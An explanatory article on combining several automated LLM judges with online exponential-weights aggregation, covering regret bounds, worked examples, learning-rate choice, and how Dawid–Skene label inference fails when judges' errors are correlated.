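# Online expert aggregation for combining automated judges of model outputs

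## What problem does online aggregation of judges try to solve?

Online expert aggregation combines predictions from several sources when the correct answers arrive one at a time. The method gives each source a weight, outputs a weighted combination of the predictions, and lowers a source's weight as its errors accumulate. Computer scientists developed it around 1990 for prediction problems in general. It is well suited to evaluating language models, where developers often run several automated graders on the same output and must decide what to do when the graders disagree.

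A *judge* is an automated grader, usually a language model, that receives a prompt, another model's output and instructions, and returns a verdict. The verdict can be a rating (such as 1 to 5), a pass or fail, or a preference between two outputs. Developers use judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, compared GPT-4's verdicts with several thousand human votes and found agreement above 80%, about the rate at which humans agreed with each other.

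They also documented how judges go wrong. When they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%. When they padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list already in the answer, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9% of the time. Those models are obsolete, but *CARE* (2026) still lists position, length and a model's preference for its own outputs among the systematic biases of judges.

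### Why evaluators use panels

Suppose a company runs a customer-support chatbot. Three judges, A, B and C, built on models from different developers, grade every answer, and human raters check some of the answers. Judges that grade the same outputs form a *panel*. The human verdict on an answer is its *reference label*, which the judges are meant to predict. The *combined score* is any single number the company computes from the panel's verdicts.

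Real systems work much like this. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployment in which human raters label about 300 outputs a week. The team samples from outputs the judge approved, sent for revision or dropped, and favours newer items, where the judge is most likely to drift away from human opinion. The team uses the labels to detect drift and re-tune judges. Online aggregation would use the same labels to shift weight from one judge to another.

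The usual argument for a panel is that judges from different developers have different quirks, which partly cancel out. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared a panel of three small models with GPT-4 alone. On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human graders, corrected for chance, was 0.76 against GPT-4's 0.63, and the panel cost about a seventh as much to run. GPT-4's agreement ranged from 0.52 to 0.73 depending on how its prompt was worded, so part of the gap came from the prompt. On another question set, the best of the three small models did slightly better alone than the panel did.

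A second reason to use several judges arises when the judge models are themselves being tested. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, call multiple judges essential in that case because a model may grade its own answers too kindly. The successor benchmark, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 to check whether a response stays faithful to a supplied document. On 320 human-rated responses, Gemini passed 83% of those that humans had passed and GPT-5 passed 73%, so the judges differ in strictness as well as in overall accuracy. But for a different part of the benchmark, the same team used one judge after finding that a mixed panel ranked the models the same way.

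### The common ways to combine verdicts

The simplest combined score is the mean, which suits ratings. Verga and colleagues averaged scores from 1 to 5 because three judges often produced no majority, but took a vote where verdicts were either correct or incorrect. If the judges supply probabilities, an evaluator can average those instead, which keeps information that a verdict alone omits. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgeMoE* that two judges may both return a 4 even though one puts nearly all its probability on 4 and the other spreads it over 3, 4 and 5.

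A majority vote counts every judge equally, which ignores differences in skill. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proposes weights computed from each judge's accuracy. If the judges' errors are independent, the best weight in a two-way verdict for a judge with accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), a formula also given in *Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025). A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better judge outvotes five of the weaker ones. If all the judges are equally good, weighting adds nothing. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves that, for independent judges only a little better than chance, the advantage of weighting over a plain majority grows with the variance of the judges' accuracies.

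Judges' accuracies usually come from a batch of human labels collected beforehand. Another approach, which began with Dawid and Skene in 1979, infers each judge's error rates from how the judges agree with one another. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) does this for five judges comparing pairs of dialogues. It estimates two rates per judge, one for each possible true preference, while training a small model to predict which dialogue is better.

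More elaborate schemes let the weights depend on the item. JudgeMoE trains a small network to weight six judges separately for each example. Its scores followed human ratings more closely than those of an equally weighted pool, but on the original benchmark its advantage over the best single judge was too small to be conclusive. The network also stays fixed after training. If the provider of judge B updates the underlying model in March, a network trained in January will still weight judge B based on the old model's behavior.

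### The online protocol

An online method fits nothing in advance. It runs through the same cycle for every chatbot answer:

1. An answer arrives.
2. Each judge reports its verdict, here the probability that a human rater would pass the answer.
3. The method issues the combined score, the average of the three probabilities under the current weights. Nobody has yet seen the reference label.
4. A human rater may check the answer and supply the label. In the textbook version this happens every time.
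5. If a label has arrived, the method computes a loss for each judge and for the combined score.
6. The method lowers each judge's weight according to its loss and rescales the weights to sum to one. Without a label, the simplest version leaves the weights alone.

A *loss* measures how far a prediction was from the reference label on one item. A standard loss for probabilities is *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the reference label. A judge that gave that label 80% has a log loss of 0.22, and one that gave it 10% has a log loss of 2.30.

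The last step uses *exponential weights*, a rule that multiplies each judge's weight by exp(−η × loss), where the *learning rate* η is a constant that sets how fast the weights change. Because these factors multiply across items, each judge's weight is proportional to exp(−η × its total loss so far) if all judges start with equal weights.

For example, three judges, A, B and C, start with equal weights and give an answer pass probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, for a combined score of 0.57. The human rater then fails the answer. Each judge's weight is multiplied by exp(−loss), which at a learning rate of 1 equals the probability the judge gave to "fail", so 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. After rescaling to sum to 1, the new weights are about 0.08, 0.31 and 0.62. If the judges gave the same three probabilities for the next answer, the combined score would be 0.38. Moving from a weak pass to a fail after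 one label seems hasty, and a smaller learning rate would have changed the score less.

In the literature, each weighted source is called an *expert*, though the term doesn't imply expertise. Judge A can be an expert, and so can a recalibrated version of judge A or the majority vote of all three judges. The choice of experts matters because the theory compares the method with a *comparator*, a fixed expert or fixed combination of experts chosen after all the labels are in. *Regret* is the method's cumulative loss minus the comparator's on the same items. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) uses the most common version, in which the comparator is the single best expert.

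Suppose that after 200 checked answers the total log losses are 130 for judge A, 104 for B and 98 for C. Exponential weights with a learning rate of 1 would have accumulated a loss of 99.1, regardless of the order of the answers. Its regret against C, the best judge, is 1.1. Using only C would have avoided that extra loss, but nobody knew at the start that C would be best.

A method can have small regret and still predict poorly if the judge it is compared with predicts poorly. Judge C's total loss of 98 is lower than the 139 a forecaster would get by giving every answer a 50% chance, so C is useful, but it isn't especially good, and a method that nearly matches it is no better. Regret also depends on the comparator. A fixed blend of the three judges might have totalled 90, and the same run would have a regret of about 9 against that blend.

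### Bad judges and wrong beliefs about judges

A judge that grades badly is a different problem from an evaluator who is mistaken about how the judge grades. Suppose that 80% of the chatbot's answers are good, and that judge B passes 95% of the good ones but also half of the bad ones. B is poor at catching bad answers, but an evaluator who knows these rates can still calculate that an answer B passes is good with probability 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.10), or 88%, and that an answer B fails is good with probability 29%. Even a judge that got nine verdicts in ten wrong would be useful to an evaluator who knew this, because they could reverse its verdicts.

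If the evaluator wrongly believes that B passes only one bad answer in ten, its estimate of the probability that an answer B has passed is good rises from 88% to 97%, even though B has not changed. The company then releases bad answers with more confidence than it should.

The evaluator's belief here is an *error model*, a statistical account of how a judge's verdicts depend on the true label. The table of two rates per judge is a simple example. An error model, or a set of them, is *misspecified* when it does not contain the process that produced the data. If the evaluator's only mistake is entering 10% where the rate should be 50%, the set of all such tables still contains the correct one, and enough labels will identify it. The problem is harder when the form of the table is wrong. For example, all three judges might pass bad answers mainly when the answers are long. They then make a *shared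 error*, the same mistake on the same items, and a table that treats their errors as independent cannot represent this with any choice of numbers.

There is good reason to expect this harder case. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that it is a poor assumption to treat language-model judges' verdicts as independent given the true label, because the models overlap in training data, architecture and prompt templates. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges provided about as much information as two independent judges would.

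Online aggregation is appealing here because it compares predictions with labels as they come in and never fills in an error table, so its regret bound does not depend on such a table being right. It does not protect against the other problem, so if A, B and C all grade badly, the combined score may be bad too.

### From weighted majority to language models

The method comes from prediction with expert advice, a branch of learning theory. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) credit exponential weights to Vovk in 1990 and to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994. In Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm, the experts vote yes or no, the side with more weight wins, and every expert that was wrong loses a fixed share of its weight. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) gives a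 version that halves an expert's weight at each mistake, which is exponential weights with a loss of 1 per mistake and a learning rate of ln 2. Vovk's work covered a wide class of losses, including log loss.

Freund and Schapire's 1997 paper introduced the version called Hedge, which spreads weight over any set of options with bounded losses. Its regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, as *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025) recounts. *Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors* (2025), which adapts Hedge to very small labelling budgets, notes that the framework makes no assumptions about the stream of items or the labels.

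Later researchers also studied *bandit* problems, in which the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose. Combining judges is usually easier because they all grade the same answer, so one human label gives a loss for every judge. *Not-a-Bandit* (2025) uses the same advantage to choose which small model should draft text for a larger model to check, and reports that Hedge and its variants beat bandit methods on that task.

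Most recent uses with language models resemble that one because the experts produce the work rather than grade it. *LLM-Based SQL Generation* (2026) applies weighted majority to several models writing database queries. Liu and Etesami reweight models that answer questions, and criticize older methods for converging only to the best single expert when a committee might do better. *Cost-aware LLM-based Online Dataset Annotation* (2025) is closer to judging because it uses a weighted vote among models that label data, but its analysis assumes that the models err independently.

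The closest match is *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (Ghari, Peters and colleagues, 2026), which uses exponential weights to choose between a small trained rating model and a blend of that model with a larger judge. The weights are updated from occasional human labels. In a test on the quality of generated images, with humans labelling 10% of the items, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.34 for the online combination, 0.31 for the small model alone and 0.26 for the larger judge alone. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one task and two sources of ratings. Kohli tested majority voting, accuracy weights and inferred error rates on a much larger panel, but no online rule. For panels like the chatbot company's, we therefore have to rely mostly on general theory, which applies to any source of predictions, including judges.

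That leaves the company with two questions. The first is whether the combined score is robust, meaning that it stays close to the best available alternative even when every belief about the judges' errors is false. The second is how to interpret the weights if, for example, judge C ends the month with 80% of the total.

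## How do exponential weights work, and why do they need no model of the judges?

For log loss, school algebra is enough to answer the company's first question. If N judges (the experts) start with equal weights, and exponential weights runs on their log losses with a learning rate of 1, the combined score's total log loss is at most ln N above the best judge's. This holds whatever the judges report and however the human labels turn out. The bound is 1.10 for three judges and 3.91 for fifty, and it does not grow with the number of items.

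### The proof

Foster and Rakhlin (2023) prove this in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* for what they call the Bayes mixture predictor. Let pᵢ(t) be the probability that expert i gave to the label that occurred on item t, and let Lᵢ(t) be the expert's total log loss over the first t items. The log loss on item t is −ln pᵢ(t), so exp(−Lᵢ(t)) is the product pᵢ(1) × … × pᵢ(t). Let W(t) be the average of exp(−Lᵢ(t)) over the N experts. Every expert starts with zero loss, so W(0) = 1.

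1. Before item t, expert i has weight exp(−Lᵢ(t−1)) / (N × W(t−1)), because the weights must sum to 1.
2. The combined score gives the label that occurs the weighted average of the pᵢ(t). Since exp(−Lᵢ(t−1)) × pᵢ(t) = exp(−Lᵢ(t)), this average equals W(t) / W(t−1).
3. The combined score's total log loss over T items is −ln of the product of these ratios. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves −ln W(T).
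4. W(T) is an average of N numbers, none of them negative. It is therefore at least 1/N times the largest, which is exp(−Lmin), where Lmin is the best expert's total loss.
5. Taking −ln of both sides gives −ln W(T) ≤ Lmin + ln N.

With two experts, no method can guarantee a gap smaller than ln 2 between its loss and the better expert's. Suppose one judge is certain that an answer passes and the other is certain that it fails. Any combined score gives at least one of the two labels a probability of at most 50%. If that label occurs, the combined score loses at least ln 2, while the judge that predicted it loses nothing.

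### Four answers, three judges

Suppose the human verdicts on four chatbot answers are 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means pass. The judges' columns show the probability each judge gave to a pass.

| Answer | Human verdict | A | B | C | Weights before the verdict (A, B, C) | Combined score | Combined log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.817 | 0.203 |
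| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.367, 0.245, 0.388 | 0.520 | 0.735 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.613, 0.306, 0.081 | 0.747 | 0.292 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.656, 0.246, 0.097 | 0.700 | 0.357 |

C leads after the first answer, but it then gives a 90% chance of passing to an answer that the human fails. This adds 2.30 to its loss, more than twice A's total loss on all four answers. B's predictions are cautious but never badly wrong, and B overtakes C.

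The probabilities given to the correct labels multiply to 0.4032 for A, 0.1296 for B and 0.0812 for C. Dividing each product by their sum gives final weights of about 0.657, 0.211 and 0.132. The average of the three products is 0.2047, and −ln 0.2047 is 1.59, which matches the total of the last column. A's total loss is 0.91, so the regret is 0.68, below the limit of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

The same algebra shows that the regret is exactly ln(N × the best expert's final weight), which here is ln(3 × 0.657) = 0.68. Regret reaches its limit only if the best expert ends up with all the weight, and it is zero if all the experts have done equally well. In the earlier run of 200 answers, C finished with 99.8% of the weight, so the company's regret was almost at the limit of 1.10.

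A plain average of the three judges would have lost 1.45 on these four answers, so learning the weights increased the loss. The weights had shifted toward C just before its mistake, and away from C just before it was right twice. The bound does not rule this out, because the plain average is not one of the three experts. If the company added the average as a fourth expert, the regret against it could not exceed ln 4, or about 1.39.

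The starting weights don't have to be equal. If expert i starts with some other weight, step 4 uses that weight in place of 1/N, and the regret against expert i is at most ln(1 / its starting weight). If a company gave A a starting weight of 80% and B and C 10% each, its regret would be at most 0.22 against A and 2.30 against B or C.

### Where assumptions about the judges would have entered

A method that assumes independent judges treats their verdicts as separate pieces of evidence and multiplies one judge's probabilities by another's. The proof above instead multiplies each judge's own probabilities across items, which is equivalent to adding up that judge's log losses, and then averages over judges. Its five steps therefore hold even if the judges share every mistake. If the company unknowingly runs judge C twice under different names, the duplicate takes up some of the starting weight.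 The regret on the four answers rises from 0.68 to 0.84, which is still below the limit, and the limit itself rises from ln 3 to ln 4.

The judges don't need to be calibrated either. A judge is *calibrated* if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives a 90% chance of passing do pass. The proof uses C's stated probabilities as they are, even if C is overconfident. The labels don't need to follow a pattern. They can come from raters who change their minds, or from an opponent who sees the combined score and picks the label that gives it the highest loss. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) treats the entire subject this way, as the study of regret under worst-case assumptions.

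The weights also have a Bayesian interpretation, which does involve a model. In this model, exactly one judge is the true source of the labels, each human verdict is a random draw with that judge's stated probability, and each of the three judges is initially equally likely to be the source. Bayes' rule then gives each judge a posterior probability equal to its weight in the table, and the combined score is the Bayesian probability of a pass. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) points out this match at a learning rate of 1.

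It is implausible that human raters choose labels at random according to judge A's probabilities, which matters for some results about Bayesian mixtures but not for others. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the mixture is the only predictor with the lowest expected log loss when the data come from that mixture. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) uses mixtures of the same kind to build sets that contain the true parameter with a chosen probability. Its main theorems require the true distribution to be in the model class, because one step averages over data drawn from that distribution, though an appendix relaxes this requirement.

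The regret proof applies to the sequence of labels that actually arrived, without averaging over possible data. Bayes' rule is therefore safe to use for prediction even where it is doubtful as a way to represent beliefs. The proof does not explain what the weights measure when no judge is the true source of the labels.

### From graded answers to the next one

So far the guarantee covers answers that humans have already checked. To learn something about the next answer, the company has to assume that the items are independent draws from a single population, but it still doesn't have to assume anything about the judges.

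Foster and Rakhlin average the T combined predictors that the method used, one for each item. The expected log loss of this average on a fresh item is at most (ln N) / T above that of the best expert, even if no expert matches the true relation between answers and labels. With three judges and 200 checked answers, the excess is at most 0.0055 per item. The bound holds because each predictor used only earlier items, so its loss on the next item was a fair test of its performance on fresh items, and the log loss of the averaged predictor is never higher than the mean of the individual predictors' log losses.

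A company would rather use its latest weights than average over the whole history. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Aggregation with Exponential Weights is Optimal in Expectation*, proved that the latest weights work for *squared loss*, the squared difference between the prediction and the label. Lecué and Mendelson had posed the question explicitly in 2013. If predictions and labels lie between 0 and 1 and the learning rate is 1/4, the weights computed for N judges from n labelled items have an expected excess loss of at most 4 ln N / (n + 1). With five judges and 1,000 labels, this is 0.0064.

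The learning rate can't be too high or too low, though. If it is too high, the method behaves like picking the judge with the best record, which learns more slowly in the worst case. If it shrinks toward zero as labels accumulate, the weights stay too even. The guarantee is also an average over possible samples, and for some distributions the chance of drawing a sample that does noticeably worse doesn't approach zero, however many labels are collected. Even so, the theorem is a good reason to prefer weighting to the common practice of picking the single best judge on a validation set, at least when no judge is clearly ahead.

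Exponential weights can also handle infinitely many experts. *Refined Risk Bounds for Unbounded Losses via Transductive Priors* (Qian, Rakhlin and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) uses them to compete with every logistic regression on d inputs at once. On a fresh item, the method's excess log loss over the best logistic regression is of order (d ln T) / T for any distribution of inputs and labels. If the inputs were the scores of three judges, the method would be compared with the best logistic formula for combining them.

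### Bounds for other losses

Log loss suits judges that report probabilities. For other losses, only step 2 of the proof has to change. With log loss and a learning rate η of 1, exp(−η × loss) is the probability itself, so its value for the combined score equals the weighted average of its values for the experts. The proof still works if the combined score's value is *at least* that average. Mathematicians call a loss with this property *exp-concave*, and *Transitions, Losses, and Re-parameterizations* (2018) explains that the regret of the weighted average is then at most (ln N) / η.

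*Online Evidence-Containment Prediction over Text Spans under Distinct Queries* (2026) derives a regret bound for squared loss. For a label y, the function exp(−η(p − y)²) is concave in the prediction p wherever 2η(p − y)² is at most 1. When predictions and labels lie between 0 and 1, a learning rate of η = 1/2 meets this condition everywhere, and the regret is at most 2 ln N. The label can be a fraction, such as the share of three raters who passed an answer.

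A different way of combining the predictions cuts the limit from 2 ln N to (ln N) / 2. *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence* (2021) notes that squared loss is *mixable* up to a learning rate of 2, so some prediction satisfies the inequality even where the plain average does not. Vovk's aggregating algorithm finds that prediction. For each possible label y, it computes g(y), which is −(1/η) × ln of the weighted average of exp(−η × loss), and then predicts 1/2 + (g(0) − g(1)) / 2. For the first answer in the example, this gives 0.79, compared with 0.82 for the plain average.

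Absolute error and many custom scores lack this curvature, but the evaluator can still use a bound that needs only a *convex* loss between 0 and 1, meaning that the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses. De Rooij and colleagues derive it by splitting the regret into two parts. The first comes from the same cancellation as in step 3 and is at most (ln N) / η. The second is a penalty for the missing curvature, at most η/8 per item, or ηT/8 in total. Raising the learning rate η lowers the first limit but raises the second. Their sum is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives a regret bound of √(T ln N / 2).

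| Loss | How the predictions are combined | Learning rate | Limit on regret | N = 5, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Weighted average | 1 | ln N | 1.6 |
| Squared loss on [0, 1] | Weighted average | 1/2 | 2 ln N | 3.2 |
| Squared loss on [0, 1] | Aggregating algorithm | 2 | (ln N) / 2 | 0.8 |
| Any convex loss in [0, 1] | Weighted average | √(8 ln N / T), here 0.113 | √(T ln N / 2) | 28.4 |

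Squared loss is convex and bounded, so the regret limit of 28.4 in the last row applies to it, but an evaluator who uses its curvature can lower that limit to 3.2. If the best judge has an average squared loss of 0.15, its total loss over the 1,000 items is 150. A regret of 28.4 would add 19% to that total, and a regret of 3.2 would add 2%. At 10,000 items, the first limit rises to 89.7 and the second stays at 3.2.

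These theorems hold for any predictions, so they apply to language-model judges without a separate experiment. In the one direct application to judges, Ghari and colleagues blend a judge with a trained rating model. They prove a looser guarantee, that the blend's regret against the best fixed blend grows more slowly than the number of items.

### Hard votes and overconfident judges

All the bounds in the table need a combined score that can take values between the judges' predictions. If the company must output pass or fail by a fixed rule, the worst-case regret is large. Suppose one judge passes everything, another fails everything, and the human verdict is always the opposite of the rule's output. Over 1,000 answers, the rule is wrong every time. On each answer, exactly one of the two judges is right, so the better judge is wrong at most 500 times and the regret is at least 500. Foster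 and Rakhlin show that following the judge with the best record can fail in this way even on a fixed sequence of alternating labels, where no opponent responds to the rule's choices.

The method avoids this problem if, instead of averaging, it draws one judge at random with probabilities equal to the weights and issues that judge's verdict. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* presents Hedge in this form. With N judges and T answers, the expected number of errors exceeds the best judge's by at most √(T ln N / 2), which is 18.6 for two judges and 1,000 answers. The label must not depend on the draw, so the human raters should not see which verdict the method issued.

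A random verdict is odd in an evaluation pipeline, and the company can usually avoid it. It can treat each hard vote as a prediction of 0 or 1, publish the weighted share of pass votes as the score, and use squared loss. The score's total squared loss is then at most the best judge's number of errors plus 2 ln N. Rounding the score to a verdict weakens this guarantee considerably, because a wrong verdict may add as little as 1/4 to the total squared loss. The number of wrong verdicts could therefore be up to four times that total.

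Log loss is a poor fit for hard votes, which give one label 100% and the rest 0%. If a judge gives 0% to the label that occurs, its log loss is infinite and its weight drops to zero. The weight then stays at zero, because later updates only multiply it. Once every judge has made one such mistake, all the weights are zero and the method can't make a prediction. The ln N bound is then vacuous, because the best judge's loss is also infinite.

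The usual fix is *clipping*, which limits every probability to a range such as 1% to 99%. The loss from a single mistake is then at most 4.61. A judge that was right with complete certainty now loses 0.01 per item, or about 10 over 1,000 items. Clipping at 0.1% and 99.9% reduces that total to 1 but raises the maximum loss from one mistake to 6.91.

How often clipping matters depends on how the evaluator gets a probability out of a language model. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the standard calculation, which adds up the probabilities the judge assigns to all the ways of writing "yes" as its next word and divides the sum by the total for "yes" and "no". A sampled verdict keeps only one bit of this information. But these probabilities can be extreme. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared them with probabilities the judge stated when asked, using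 490 pairs of outputs. Where the word probabilities gave the first output less than a 20% chance of winning, they averaged 3%, yet that output won 31% of the time. Where the stated probabilities were below 20%, they averaged 17%, and the first output won 12% of the time.

If the judge had assigned 3% to every pair in that first group, its average log loss would have been 1.11. Assigning 50% every time would have given 0.69, so a confident judge can easily do worse than one that always answers 50%. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes overconfidence as a known trait of language-model judges, so this problem is unlikely to be specific to one test. Entering each judge twice, once as it is and once with its probabilities moved toward 50%, is a sensible precaution. Doubling the number of experts raises the log-loss limit by ln 2, or about 0.69, over the whole run.

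### Choosing the learning rate

For log loss and squared loss, there is almost no choice of learning rate left to make. The rates in the table do not depend on the number of items, and each is the highest for which the argument works with that way of combining predictions, which makes the limit (ln N) / η as small as possible. The rate with the best guarantee does not always give the lowest loss on a particular run. At a learning rate of 1/2, the regret in the four-answer example would have been 0.63 instead of 0.68, although the limit would have doubled to 2.20.

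For losses without the helpful curvature, the learning rate is harder to choose because the best rate depends on T, the number of answers the company will check, which it rarely knows in advance. *From Many Models, One* (2025), which combines macroeconomic forecasts, sets out the main options. At a rate of zero the weights never move, and at a very high rate they jump to whichever expert is ahead. Between these extremes, a rate that falls over time, 2√(ln N / t) at item t, works without knowing T in advance, but it raises the limit to √(T ln N), which is 40.1 for five judges and 1,000 items.

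AdaHedge, the method of de Rooij and colleagues, sets the learning rate from the data. At each item it measures how much extra loss the missing curvature caused, whereas the fixed-rate analysis assumes the maximum of η/8. It then sets the next learning rate to ln N divided by the total extra loss so far. While the judges agree or one judge holds nearly all the weight, the extra loss is tiny and the rate stays high. The total grows and the rate falls when the lead keeps changing among strong judges.

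The bound on AdaHedge's regret depends on the best judge's total loss. With five judges, 1,000 items and losses between 0 and 1, the bound is 50.7 if that total is 500 and 28.1 if it is 50. A fixed learning rate tuned in advance guarantees regret of at most 28.4 in both cases, so AdaHedge's guarantee offers little gain at this scale. But AdaHedge needs neither the number of items nor the range of the losses beforehand, and its regret can stop growing if one judge is clearly best.

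AdaHedge also has a weakness, which its inventors describe. A few difficult items at the start can lower the learning rate. This evens out the weights, which makes later penalties larger and lowers the rate again. They give a sequence in which one expert gains an early lead and the two then take turns being right. Following the leader has a regret of at most 1 on this sequence, while AdaHedge comes close to its worst case. Their second algorithm, FlipFlop, alternates between the two strategies and keeps its regret within a constant factor of the better of their two guarantees. A company that can use log loss or squared loss avoids this difficulty, which is a practical reason to ask judges for probabilities.

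### What the guarantee does require

The losses must be computed from the labels the company cares about. If hurried raters pass long answers without reading them, the method shifts weight toward judges that also pass long answers, and its regret against those raters' verdicts stays small. The bound does not limit its regret against the verdicts a careful expert would have given. It also covers only the items included in the sum, so answers without a human label need a separate argument.

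The learning rate must match the range of the losses. According to *Mixability of Integral Losses* (2019), the highest safe rate for averaging under squared loss is 1 / (2 × range²). For ratings from 1 to 5 the range is 4, so the rate falls from 1/2 to 1/32 and the limit for five judges becomes 51.5, which is the same guarantee in larger units. If the rate stayed at 1/2, a single four-point miss would multiply a judge's weight by 0.0003 instead of the correct 0.61. For losses without the curvature, *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives a limit that grows in proportion to the range. If nobody knows the range in advance, *Online Algorithm for Aggregating Experts' Predictions with Unbounded Quadratic Loss* (2025) offers a version for squared loss whose regret scales with the largest loss observed.

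The guarantee applies to a total, so any single combined score can still be badly off. In the example, the human failed the second answer, but the method had given it a 52% chance of passing, even though judge A had given it 20%.

The bound compares the company's total loss with that of the best single expert over the whole run. Suppose judge A has an average log loss of 0.2 on the first 500 answers and 0.9 on the next 500, and judge C has the reverse. Each has a total loss of 550, so the bound guarantees only that the company's total loss is at most 550.7. Using A for the first 500 answers and C for the rest would have given a total loss of 200.

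## What happens when the model of the judges' errors is wrong?

The regret bound depends on human labels. The main alternative infers each answer's true label and each judge's reliability from the judges' verdicts, without human labels. To do this, it must assume a model of the judges' errors, and its results can be badly wrong if that model is misspecified.

### Inferring labels from verdicts

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, designed the method for patient records, which contain errors and where nobody knows the patient's true response. For a panel that passes or fails chatbot answers, their model includes the share of answers that are good and, for each judge, the share of good answers it passes and the share of bad answers it passes. The model also assumes that the judges err independently given the true label.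 If we know that an answer is bad, then learning that judge A passed it should not change the probability that judge B did.

If the company knew all these numbers, Bayes' rule would give the probability that an answer is good. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* writes the result as a weighted vote. The log-odds start at ln(share of good answers / share of bad answers). Each judge's verdict then adds ln(how often the judge gives that verdict to good answers / how often it gives it to bad ones). A judge that passes 95% of good answers and 50% of bad ones adds only 0.64 when it passes an answer but subtracts 2.30 when it fails one, because it rarely fails a good answer.

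The company doesn't know these numbers, so Dawid and Skene estimate them with the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between labels and rates:

1. Guess the probability that each answer is good, for example from the share of judges that passed it.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional labels, and use them to compute the share of good answers and each judge's two rates.
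3. Use the rates to recompute the probability that each answer is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This works well when the judges err independently. Suppose half of the answers are good and three judges are each right 80% of the time, on good and bad answers alike. When all three agree, they are right 98.5% of the time, and when they split two to one, the majority is right 80% of the time. Using these probabilities as the score gives an average log loss of 0.28. Using a single judge's verdict with 80% confidence gives an average loss of 0.50, and exponential weights over the three judges guarantees only a loss close to that.

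### How two near-copies mislead the method

Now suppose that judge C runs on a slightly retrained version of judge B's model. C repeats B's verdict on 90% of the answers and judges the other 10% independently. All three judges are still right 80% of the time. When B and C pass an answer that A fails, the probability that the answer is good is only 52%, because B and C together provide little more evidence than one judge, and A's verdict nearly cancels theirs out.

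A company that knew the judges' accuracies but assumed independence would count the same evidence twice and report 80%. The Dawid–Skene estimate is much worse because the assumption also distorts the estimated accuracies. B and C usually form a majority, so the first round of EM puts their accuracy at 88% and A's at 79%. The next round therefore gives B and C more weight, which makes A's disagreements look like errors and moves the estimates to 96% and 70%. They settle at 98.4% for B and C and 69% for A.

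With these estimates, when B and C pass an answer and A fails it, the method assigns a 99.94% probability that the answer is good. B and C agree with each other but not with A on 30% of the answers. The method's average log loss is 1.44, more than twice the loss from always predicting 50%.

Collecting more unlabelled answers would not help. Three judges can produce eight patterns of passes and fails, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers, and the model has seven parameters to fit. In this case it reproduces all eight frequencies exactly. A panel in which B and C were excellent, independent judges and A was mediocre would produce the same frequencies, so we would need labels to tell the two panels apart.

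Torrance (1994) found the same pattern in a master's thesis on latent class methods, which include Dawid and Skene's. These methods underestimate the error rates of dependent observers and overestimate those of independent ones. Torrance considered them most dangerous for medical tests when a disease is rare and false positives are common. A company faces similar conditions when it screens for rare unsafe answers with judges that raise many false alarms.

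With real judges, Dawid–Skene can do much better or much worse than a majority vote. *CARE* reports that it picked the better summary 70.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the majority vote. On a set of human preferences between chatbot responses, it was right only 55.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the majority vote. Dependence between the judges' errors may not explain all of that loss, but an evaluator without labels would not have known that the majority vote was more accurate.

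### Modelling dependence between pairs of judges

One remedy is to include the dependence between judges in the model. The Ising model, which comes from physics, does this by giving each judge j a number hⱼ for its tendency to pass answers and each pair of judges j and k a number Wⱼₖ, which is positive if the two tend to pass the same answers. The probability of a pattern of verdicts, given the true label, is proportional to exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ), where Jⱼ is 1 if judge j passes the answer and 0 otherwise, and the second sum runs over pairs.

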